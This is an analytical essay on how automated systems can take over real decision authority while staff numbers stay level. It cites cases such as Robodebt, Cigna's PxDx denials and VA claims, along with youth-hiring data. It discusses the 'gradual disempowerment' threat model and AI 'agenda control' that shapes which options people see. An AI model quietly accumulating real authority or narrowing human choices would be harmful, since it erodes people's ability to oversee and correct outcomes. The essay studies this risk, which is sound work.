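# Stable staff numbers and the transfer of decisions to automated systems

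## Staff numbers, decision authority and gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces their labour and judgement. Employment figures could show early signs of this, because the process would begin with the replacement of human work, but they would not show a loss of influence among people who keep their jobs.

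In Polish job centres in the mid-2010s, software scored each unemployed person on "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", then assigned a category that affected which programmes the person could enter. Clerks kept their posts and could in theory change the category. But *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the software recorded every change and clerks had to type in a justification, while those who confirmed the computer's proposal had nothing to explain. Automation had gone further in Dutch student grant administration by the early 1980s. Officers were formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*).

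### Headcount, decisions and discretion

Headcount is the number of people who work in an organisation, an occupation or an economy, regardless of what they do. A decision determines the outcome of a case, such as whether a claimant receives a benefit or whether a driver gets a warning or a fine. Decision authority is the power to make that decision. Most office jobs combine decisions with other tasks, such as collecting documents and explaining results to the public, so a worker who no longer makes decisions can spend the whole day on the other tasks.

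Discretion is the range of outcomes a person may choose between under the rules that bind them. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), the classic account, studies teachers, police officers, welfare clerks and other public employees who deal with citizens directly. Police officers decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook, and prison guards decide which looks from inmates amount to "silent insolence". Lipsky argues that such choices together become the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature wrote. Detailed rules do not necessarily remove discretion, since a rulebook can be so long and contradictory that staff have to choose which parts to enforce. Discretion also varies by task, and police officers on traffic duty have little.

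One of Lipsky's examples shows how much discretion staff can find within restrictive rules. Hospitals for American military veterans could not treat outpatients, except for tests before a planned admission. Doctors put many patients on the pre-admission list, but few of them were admitted. When the authorities allowed outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into its new programme in five months, while its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. Lipsky infers that the doctors had been using the exception to treat people as they thought right.

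Lipsky gives several reasons why discretion survives attempts to remove it. Two are that the situations are too complicated for programmed instructions and that they call for a response to the particular human being. Both depend partly on what programs can do, so better software weakens them. Another reason is that clients and workers want to believe that a person decides the case, and this belief helps to make the welfare state legitimate. This reason does not depend on what programs can do. An agency that wants to preserve the belief has a motive to keep staff at the counter even after they have lost their discretion.

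### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors that they barely control, and top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

Their model has a superior, who holds the formal right, and a subordinate, who makes recommendations. Several projects look alike at the start, and at least one of them would do serious harm. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability E, at a cost that rises with E. The subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed superior picks the best project and gains B. If only the subordinate knows, the subordinate recommends a personal favourite and the superior accepts it, for fear of choosing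 something worse. The superior then gains αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the two parties' interests match. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The superior's expected payoff is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of learning.

The middle term describes the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. If e is 0.95 and E is 0.9, the subordinate's recommendation determines the choice in about 10% of the projects that go ahead. If the superior takes on too many other duties and E falls to 0.1, that share rises to about 90%. The superior still signs off on every project, and the organisation still employs two people.

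By the same formula, the better an adviser's recommendations are, the less reason the superior has to learn enough to question them. The benefit of a small increase in E is proportional to B(1 − eα), which is 0.75B with a poor adviser (e and α both 0.5) and about 0.1B with a very good one (both 0.95). Rubber-stamping a very good adviser's recommendations is therefore a sensible use of the superior's time, and real authority passes to the adviser without anyone reassigning it.

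Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, who make an effort and have interests of their own, so software fits their model only loosely. The key step still applies because it depends on who has the information. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws the practical consequence that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. An explanation or a confidence score alone does not meet that standard.

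The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a current example. In July 2026 its acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, told a House subcommittee that a trained employee, not AI, decides every disability claim, FedScoop reported. His statement concerns formal authority. The department also uses a machine-learning tool, Automated Decision Support, to retrieve information for the claim file. The tool is not meant to replace trained claims processors, according to the department's inventory, which Government Executive (2026) quotes. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at the VA, told The War Horse, a newsroom that covers military life, that about 86% of a claim's pending time went on gathering evidence, making sense of it and providing a decision. The decision itself is one of the quickest steps.

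The tool therefore affects what the employee knows when signing. Employees who treat the file as complete, rather than going back to the original records, hand part of their real authority to the tool, and any mistake in the file passes into the outcome. Hogan (2026) reports in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that VA employees say such mistakes occur and can delay or deny benefits. Much of the public argument has been about jobs. In July officials promised that AI would not replace claims processors, and Democrats worried about staffing levels, according to Robles (2026) in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. Even if the department keeps that promise in full, real authority could still move from employees to the tool.

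### Why human work might protect human influence

The best-known statement of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). Most accounts of catastrophic AI risk involve misuse or a sudden seizure of control by an AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower route to catastrophe that requires neither a hostile AI nor a sudden jump in ability.

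*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them doing so partly through explicit acts, such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. People also have implicit influence, because institutions need human labour and thought to function and so have to accommodate those who supply them. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and consumers have money to spend mainly because they earn wages. The share of output that goes to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgement in applying the law, a point for which the paper cites Lipsky.

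If AI takes over human labour and thinking, the implicit channel weakens, and so does much of the explicit one. A strike has little force against an employer who can do without the strikers. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. These problems also spread from the economy to politics, because companies can use their growing economic power to influence legislators and public opinion. By the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be irreversible.

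*Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that the implicit channel is hard to recognise, because nobody has seen a society without it. The paper's nearest evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to them. This evidence is suggestive, but such states differ from others in many ways besides their revenue.

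Human judgement inside an institution can also work against the people it serves. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule that took the choice of housing project away from its staff, in order to integrate the projects racially. Lipsky recounts that staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white applicants got round the rule by stretching its exceptions, tipping off favoured applicants and finding some files while others stayed lost. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people can push back on institutions, for better or worse, as long as those institutions need people to run them. They do not claim that existing institutions are just.

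On this view, the implicit channel runs through work, but counting workers measures only part of their influence. A job brings a wage, which gives the worker weight as a consumer and taxpayer, and payroll data track wages well. A job may also require the worker to exercise judgement, but payroll data do not record whether the worker still does so. The clerk in the Polish job centre, for example, drew a salary whether or not the clerk exercised any judgement.

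Kulveit and colleagues see a related problem with economic statistics generally. They describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which output grows and people remain wealthy while their part in economic decisions shrinks, so apparent prosperity hides the change. They therefore call for measures beyond labour's share of output, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They leave open how to distinguish AI that extends a person's abilities from AI that displaces the person's influence. The RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), expects no clear moment of loss, because each act of delegation may be reasonable, yet thousands or millions of them may together leave no human really deciding.

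### Where an official's authority can go

When officials lose real authority, it can pass to senior managers, to the people who design or buy the automated system, or to the system itself, and only the last of these is a transfer to machines.

An automated system has real authority over a decision when the official who signs it has formed no view of the case and nobody who built or ordered the system chose that result for cases of that kind. A machine-learning model that scores loan applicants can meet this test, because its developers choose the data and the objective but the training produces the rule. *From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 interview study, found something close to this in finance, where the system held authority over the consequential decision and workers were left to explain it to customers. In healthcare, however, clinicians kept the final decision, and one called the human "still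 the gold standard". Interviews like these can show that an arrangement exists, but not how common it is.

The phrase "a system's authority" is shorthand. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's outputs, although the machine does not hold authority as an office-holder does. A system can also influence a decision without issuing it. Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which AI does not vote but shapes the options that people see, so the options it leaves out never come up.

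Where people wrote the rules into the software, Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts take over the discretion that officials used to have. Somebody has to decide which definition of income the program will use and what a vague word in the statute will mean, and that choice then applies to every case. When Poland's labour ministry introduced a profiling algorithm, job-centre clerks lost authority largely to people in other offices. The ministry refused to disclose the algorithm until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, have since traced discrepancies and "backstage decision-making" in the algorithm's development.

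Managers can take away workers' discretion without computers. Lipsky describes an ongoing conflict in which managers restrict workers' discretion to secure results and workers resist. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* reports that some later commentators argue managers have won this conflict through procedures, budgets and surveillance, and contrasts that view with Lipsky's doubts that management can ever run so smoothly. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK* examines about 25 years of reform, mainly among school teachers and social workers, and finds that professionals' capacity to make their own rules at street level counts for much less than it did. The cause there is managerial reform, but if new software had been introduced in the same years, it would have been easy to attribute the change to the software.

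These cases are easy to confuse because the clerk does the same thing in all of them, which is to confirm an answer on a screen. To tell them apart, one can ask who could have predicted the outcome and who could change the rule. If the answer is a legal team or a director, people still hold the authority, although fewer of them, and courts and voters have someone to address. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish the concentration of power in a small group of humans from the transfer of power to AI systems. Mixed cases are fairly common. For example, a manager who sets the score above which a model's recommendation takes effect determines roughly how many people get the benefit, while the model determines which ones.

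### What can a count of employees reveal?

Authority can move to any of these places while the number of officials stays the same. What, then, can someone learn about decisions from a count of employees, and what can they not learn?

Headcount does limit how much human attention an agency can give its cases, because staff have only so many working hours. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop, a person who oversees what an AI tool does, had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. According to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Rojas wanted the tools to do the work and report back, under tight restrictions. On that account, cuts in staff and contract support directly reduced human control, and a falling headcount would have been a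 fair warning of that loss.

A stable headcount does not show that people still make the decisions, because it does not measure what staff do with their time. Even a correct forecast of job losses would not show who decides. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) compares the effective costs of human and AI agents for a given task to predict where AI will replace people. It does not determine whether the AI agent then has formal authority or whether a human manager keeps final responsibility.

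## How staff numbers can stay level while decisions move

An organisation needs as many people as it takes to get through its work. For an office that handles cases, the usual calculation is

staff needed = the sum over all tasks of (cases × human minutes per case) ÷ the minutes one employee works in a year.

The staffing total adds up the hours spent on each task, such as deciding claims or answering the telephone, regardless of who determines the outcome of a claim. An hour that an official spends deciding a claim counts the same as an hour spent explaining the computer's decision to the claimant.

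Courts use this formula to plan staffing. The National Center for State Courts' *Workload Assessment Study for Indiana Trial Court Judicial Officers* (2024) applies it to judges, magistrates and other judicial officers, 497 of whom logged their time for four weeks. They spent 334,072 minutes on misdemeanours in 19 working days, or about 3.7 million minutes a year. That is 41 minutes for each of the 90,336 cases filed, compared with 1,692 minutes for a murder case. A judicial officer works 102,240 minutes a year and has 83,070 left for cases after meetings, travel and administration, so misdemeanours alone require about 45 officers. If software began to choose the sentences but judicial officers still spent 41 minutes per case on hearings and paperwork, misdemeanours would still require about 45 officers. The World Health Organization's method for staffing clinics uses the same principle.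 According to WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*, businesses had long used it before health services adopted it in the late 1990s.

### Sixty employees, before and after

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 applications a year and an official spends 60 minutes on each. Each employee works 100,000 minutes a year, close to the Indiana figure, so the office needs 60 people, who decide every case.

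Five years later, the office receives 300,000 applications and software decides each one. Employees check the decisions, hear appeals and answer enquiries.

| Task | Cases a year | Minutes per case | Staff needed | Who determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0: deciding applications | 100,000 | 60 | 60 | Officials |
| Year 5: checking results | 300,000 | 10 | 30 | Software, if the checks change nothing |
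| Year 5: hearing appeals | 15,000 | 120 | 18 | Officials |
| Year 5: answering enquiries | – | 1.2 million in total | 12 | No outcome at stake |

The office still employs 60 people, and its payroll records for the two years could be identical. If the checks don't change any decisions, people now decide only the appeals, which are 5% of cases.

The 5% share of outcomes determined by people is a lower limit. If the checkers changed one result in fifty, people would determine another 6,000 outcomes and their share would rise to about 7%. A checker who works out the answer independently before agreeing with the software has also exercised judgement. The override rate, which is how often checkers change a recommendation, needs to be measured separately.

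Suppose instead that software takes over only the typing and filing. The office still receives 100,000 applications, but each takes 30 minutes instead of 60, so it needs 30 people, half as many as before. Officials still decide every case. Anyone who tracked only headcount would worry about this office and overlook the one where software determines the results.

Headcount stays level when the number of cases grows by the same factor as the time spent on each case shrinks. In the example, there are three times as many cases and each takes a third of the time. An exact balance would be a coincidence, but several pressures keep staff numbers up after software has taken over decisions.

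### What holds headcount up

Organisations tend to make more decisions when each one takes less work. Compliance officers at Australia's Department of Human Services used to review about 20,000 welfare files a year in which a recipient's reported income did not match tax records. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide pay details, according to barnoldlaw (2023), a legal blog that summarises the findings of a royal commission. Under Robodebt, the scheme that replaced these reviews from 2015, the department could raise a debt on the tax data alone, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a November 2016 press release in which the responsible minister announced 20,000 interventions a week. To review every file the old way at that rate, the department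 would have needed about 52 times as many officers. Information Age, in its account of the commission's findings, reports that the government removed people from the process in order to do a year's cases in a week.

Software can also make decisions that nobody made before. In 2023, former executives told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that processing a denial by hand can cost a US health insurer a few hundred dollars. The insurer Cigna therefore used to pay many small bills without reviewing them. Its PxDx system compares claims with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for each diagnosis, and flags mismatches for denial. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The company had been paying those claims automatically, without a doctor's review, so the denials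 would not replace decisions that doctors had been making.

People's share of decisions can therefore fall even if they still make all the decisions they made before. If the 60 officials in the example went on deciding their 100,000 cases and software decided 200,000 new ones, nobody's duties would change, but the human share would drop to a third.

Automation also creates work for people, who have to check results, correct mistakes and deal with objections. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Zhou, a worker in Hangzhou, China, had a job checking sentences generated by an AI system. In InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023), Australia's government services minister said the government had created thousands of permanent public-service posts after Robodebt. Those posts may have restored some human judgement, but their number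 is not a measure of how much.

The amount of appeal work depends on how many people object. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A single appeal can take far more human time than the original decision. When the physician Nick van Terheyden contested the denial of a $350 blood test, a second Cigna doctor upheld it. An outside doctor reviewed the medical record and overturned the denial seven months after the test.

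Laws that require a human signature may protect the job without ensuring that a person makes the decision. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found in company documents that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", rejected that description of its process and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

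By ProPublica's figures, all 300,000 signatures took about 100 hours, roughly a third of one doctor's working time over the two months. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have occupied about 180 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. A rule that requires a doctor's signature therefore preserves doctors' jobs only in proportion to the time each signature takes. Because the list determined the outcome here, real authority passed from the reviewing doctors to the people who wrote the list.

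Courts have not yet decided whether such a signature meets the insurer's obligations. Courthouse News reported that in March 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action against Cigna proceed because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care. According to a joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), both sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, and the trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027.

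Other rules protect the job directly. Zhou's employer eventually gave the checking role to AI, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court included the dispute among the model cases it published in April 2026. According to Caixin Global, companies may not dismiss employees solely to replace them with cheaper AI, and must retrain them or reassign them on reasonable terms. NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that an arbitration panel in an earlier Beijing case held that a firm's switch to AI was a business choice, not an uncontrollable event, and that the dismissal shifted the cost of the change onto the employee. A company that follows these rulings can have the same headcount after software has taken over the work.

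When the governor signed New York State's LOADinG Act in December 2024, it required impact assessments and meaningful human review of certain automated decisions, and it protected state employees' jobs, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The state repealed the review rules in February 2025, restored part of them that December and repealed them again in February 2026, each time before they took effect. The job protections remain and now also cover counties, cities and school districts. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes these protections, traces the whole sequence in *New York’s LOADinG Act*.

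New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) contains the current wording. It bars uses of AI that cause public employees to lose positions, hours or pay, and it also bars the "transfer of existing duties and functions" from employees to an AI system. Read broadly, the ban on transfers would also keep decisions with people, and the Manhattan Institute expects it to block almost any gain in productivity. But the ban covers only duties that employees already perform, and the state's definition of AI excludes simple rule-based systems, which can also decide cases. An official who confirms a recommendation on a screen may still count as performing the duty. The Manhattan Institute found no published dispute that would settle such questions. The protections expire on 1 July 2028.

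Even without legal protection, staff numbers adjust slowly. An office may employ more or fewer people than the formula says it needs. Indiana had the equivalent of 498.79 full-time judicial officers but needed 468.66 under the formula. Union County had one judicial officer and enough work for 0.36 of one, while Allen County had 23 and needed about 28.

Small time savings are especially hard to turn into a smaller staff. In a British trial that the Manhattan Institute describes, 20,000 civil servants had an AI assistant and reported saving 26 minutes a day, about a twentieth of a working day. When twenty people each save a twentieth of their time, no particular post becomes unnecessary. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute estimated that saving one minute on each of 143 million government transactions a year would free 1,200 years of working time, but those minutes would be scattered across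 many offices.

Employers who want to avoid dismissals wait for people to leave. If 5% of the 60 employees leave each year and the office replaces none of them, 57 remain after one year and 46 after five. Software can take over the decisions on the day it goes live, but the payroll would show three departures in the first year, which look like ordinary turnover.

### The case for watching headcount

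Headcount limits how much time staff can spend on decisions. The average limit, in human minutes per decision, is total staff working time divided by the number of decisions issued. In the example, it falls from 60 to 20. Headcount alone does not show this fall, but an agency can easily calculate it from its headcount and caseload.

The 20 minutes of human time is an average, and most applicants receive less. It is made up of ten minutes for checking, six for appeals and four for enquiries. For an applicant who does not appeal, only the ten minutes of checking could affect the result.

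A very low figure for human minutes per decision is strong evidence that people are not deciding individual cases, because nobody can study a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A higher figure is much weaker evidence that people are deciding them, because staff may spend the time on work that does not affect the outcome. A fall in the figure also does not show that decisions have moved. In the office that automated only its typing and filing, the figure fell from 60 to 30, but officials still decided everything.

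To interpret the figure, an agency has to know how its staff use the minutes and how many minutes a sound decision requires. Indiana's judicial officers logged their time by case type and activity, which answers much of the first question. The National Center for State Courts acknowledges that such records don't show how much time judges should spend. It asked them about this separately, and half of those who responded named heavy caseloads and workloads as an obstacle to doing their work to their own satisfaction.

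Another argument concerns power: institutions have to accommodate the people whose work they need. Employees can refuse an order, strike or report wrongdoing, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. AI systems, if their operators control them successfully, do not challenge authority out of personal conviction. On this view, a stable headcount is reassuring whatever tasks the employees do, because an office with 60 employees still has 60 people who might object.

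That leverage depends on what a strike would stop. In Year 0, a strike by all 60 officials would stop every decision. In Year 5, the software can keep issuing decisions without the 30 checkers, whose work by assumption changes no results. A strike by the 18 appeal officers would delay 15,000 cases, and one by the 12 enquiry staff would leave callers without an answer but delay no decisions. A strike by all 60 would therefore hold up only one outcome in twenty, while the 30 staff in the office that halved its numbers could still stop every decision.

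Job protection does not restore the leverage that employees lose when their employer no longer needs their work. A court or statute can keep them in their jobs, with a wage and some security, but the employer can wait out a strike and save money on wages.

A law that requires a doctor's signature on each denied claim gives doctors back some leverage, since an insurer cannot lawfully deny claims if they all refuse to sign. But the faster a doctor can sign, the fewer doctors the insurer has to persuade. At 1.2 seconds per signature, one willing doctor could sign two months of denials in 100 hours.

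Reporting wrongdoing requires knowledge and access, which employees can have even if they have little say over outcomes and their employer could do without their work. ProPublica learned how PxDx worked partly from former Cigna doctors who had used it and a former executive who had helped conceive it. An office with no staff has no such witnesses, so headcount does measure one safeguard. That safeguard weakens when employees stop opening the files, because a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds can describe the practice to a journalist but cannot say which patients had valid claims.

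## What employment and usage statistics show about AI

National employment statistics, like the payroll of the sixty-person office, do not record who decides each case. As of late 2026, they show no general fall in employment due to AI. In the United States and France, however, employers are hiring fewer young people into occupations where AI can do much of the work. A transfer of decisions to software could explain this, but so could several other causes.

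### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. They ranked occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far language models could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Their comparison starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

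Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% by June 2026, and employment in the most exposed group by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations rose by about 10%. Because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, their losses barely affect the total.

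The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this decline was at least as large as the one among young workers in the least exposed occupations.

French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. They also found that fewer contracts ended, and that firms reporting intensive use of AI do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall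 at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, based on labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI is more likely to replace human work. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs it is more likely to replace.

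The Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people of all ages and found that since 2019 they have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. The rates at which people lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal between the two groups. The period starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI cannot explain the whole change.

Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Statistics Canada study, has no doubt that AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs, but says "it may not be eliminating entire jobs right now". An employer can redefine a job by transferring its decisions to an automated system, and the survey will still count it as one job.

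### Other explanations for weak hiring

None of these studies isolates the effect of AI, and hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken before ChatGPT was released. The US think tank EIG (2026) finds that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Employment falls later, because a firm that cuts recruitment shrinks only as people leave. On this account, the decline in employment from November 2022 is the delayed result of an earlier slowdown in hiring.

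Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. Others point to remote work. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research finding that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. The effects of remote work are hard to separate from those of AI because the same jobs tend to suit both. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) notes, in discussing the French figures, that the easier a job is to do from home, the easier it is to automate.

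Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations on a sample of firms tracked from 2018. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and 15.2 points after adjusting for remote work. A hiring freeze in 2022 also explains the start of the decline better than its continuation. The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

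Education is a more serious difficulty, because the gap falls to 9.1 points when the economists allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. With all three adjustments, it is 8.0 points with a standard error of 5.7, so it could plausibly be zero. This may mean that something else has hurt young graduates, or that AI affects them because it is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The economists present their results as descriptive facts and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. It is reasonable to think that AI has contributed to weaker hiring of young Americans, but the size of its contribution is still unknown.

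Employers' explanations for redundancies are not conclusive. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

### Does a fall in entry-level hiring mean that decisions have moved?

Even if AI did cause the fall, that would not show that software now makes decisions people used to make. The two could plausibly be linked, though. Employers can stop recruiting more quickly and cheaply than they can dismiss people, so a change in who does the work should affect hiring first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners.

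In a bank or a benefits office, such tasks include assembling the file, comparing it with the rules and drafting a recommendation. Beginners rarely have the formal right to decide, but like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, they have real authority whenever their superior does not know enough to question their recommendations. Suppose a lender stops hiring junior analysts and uses an AI model to draft credit recommendations. The senior officer still signs every loan, and no one has lost a job. If the officer questions the AI's recommendations no more than he or she questioned the analysts', the AI now has the influence over the outcome that the analysts had. Payroll data would show the ADP pattern of fewer young recruits and stable employment among experienced staff.

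The payroll data would look the same if the beginners had only retyped forms and requested missing documents, work that gave them no influence over decisions. Human control could even increase if the senior officer used the time saved to read each file more closely.

Transferring decisions to automated systems can also increase entry-level hiring. In the sixty-person office, the software created 30 posts for checking results, and an employer might well fill these with beginners because the work looks simpler than deciding a case from scratch.

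Telling these cases apart would require data from inside the firm after junior hiring fell. It would help to know whether senior staff spend more or less time on each file, and whether they change the software's drafts as often as they used to change the juniors' drafts. Labour force surveys and payroll records contain neither measure.

### Hours, occupations, pay and the labour share

Other economic statistics have the same weakness. They may or may not change when software takes over decisions, and they often change for other reasons.

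| Series | What a transfer of decisions could do | What else could cause the same movement |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | No change, or a slow fall as people leave | Weak demand, budget cuts |
| Hours worked | No change if checking and appeals fill the day, otherwise a fall | Fewer orders, more part-time work |
| Vacancies | Fewer for people who prepare or decide cases, more for checkers | Higher interest rates, earlier over-hiring |
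| Occupational mix | Fewer case officers and more technical staff, or no change if job titles stay the same | Outsourcing, growth of one industry over another |
| Wages | A fall if the job needs less judgement, a rise if only hard cases remain | A weak or tight labour market |
| Labour share of income | A fall if output grows faster than pay | Higher profit margins, automation of physical work |

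Vacancies respond fastest, but they also react strongly to the business cycle. In Canada the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026. This could be an effect of AI, but the rate had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then adjusted.

Statistics on the occupational mix depend on job titles. ADP assigns each worker an occupation using a standardised job title, job descriptions and industry data. A claims examiner who now confirms a computer's results still counts as a claims examiner in such data unless the employer changes the title. The exposure scores have a similar limitation because they estimate what AI could do in an occupation. Loan officers at two banks get the same score even if only one bank has automated its lending.

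Employers might pay less for a job that no longer requires judgement, so pay could in principle reveal that change. In the ADP data so far, employment has adjusted rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Employers seldom cut the base pay of existing staff, so wages may be a late indicator.

The labour share deserves more attention, because Kulveit and colleagues treat labour's part in the economy as one of the main supports of human influence. It is the part of a firm's or country's value added that goes to workers as pay, where value added is revenue minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. It can be written as

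labour share = total pay ÷ value added = average pay per worker ÷ value added per worker.

Suppose a retailer has value added of $100 million and pays its staff $60 million, a labour share of 60%. Software then takes over its pricing decisions, sales improve, and value added rises to $120 million while pay stays the same. The labour share falls to 50%. But if the software had chosen the same prices as the staff, the share would have stayed at 60%, even though the staff no longer set any prices. If the staff had kept every decision and raised prices enough to increase value added to $120 million, the share would also have fallen to 50%.

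Employment in computer programming has declined over the past two years in both France and the United States while value added has risen, according to INSEE (2026), the French statistics office. Value added per worker must therefore have risen, and the labour share in programming must have fallen unless average pay rose just as fast. Neither change shows whether programmers or AI systems decide what the software does.

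A large, lasting fall in the labour share would still be evidence that people were losing the influence that wages give them as consumers and taxpayers.

### What surveys of businesses ask

Statistical offices and central banks also ask firms about AI. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, conducted between February and April 2026. Two-thirds of the firms with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The survey distinguishes between experimental, limited and intensive use. Of the firms that used generative AI, 31% said they had already seen productivity gains.

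The result depends heavily on the wording of the question. EIG cites a narrower US survey question about using AI to produce goods or services. By the third quarter of 2025, only 12% of large US businesses reported such use. The two figures come from different countries and dates, but part of the gap probably reflects the difference in wording. A firm whose office staff draft emails with a chatbot uses AI in a support function, and might reasonably answer no to the US question.

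Neither question is about decisions. A company where employees use AI to summarise meetings can give the same answer as one where a model rejects job applicants without review. Even a question about how heavily companies use AI does not show this difference, because the first company may use it all day and the second for only a few seconds per applicant. Some firms that have automated their decisions may truthfully answer that they do not use AI, because simple data matching can be enough to automate a decision, as in Robodebt.

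Firms' expectations about jobs also differ. Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Banque de France (2026) analyses a survey of euro-area firms in which manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This does not show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more willing to invest in AI. But it does mean that a firm can plan both to use much more AI and to employ more people, in which case its headcount would rise whether or not it delegated decisions to automated systems.

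A more useful survey would cover a specific type of decision, such as approving a loan or shortlisting an applicant, and record how many the firm made last year, how many took effect without a person examining the case, and how often a reviewer changed the result. Firms may not have these numbers readily available, but they would be direct evidence of whether people or automated systems make the decisions.

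### What AI companies' usage data show

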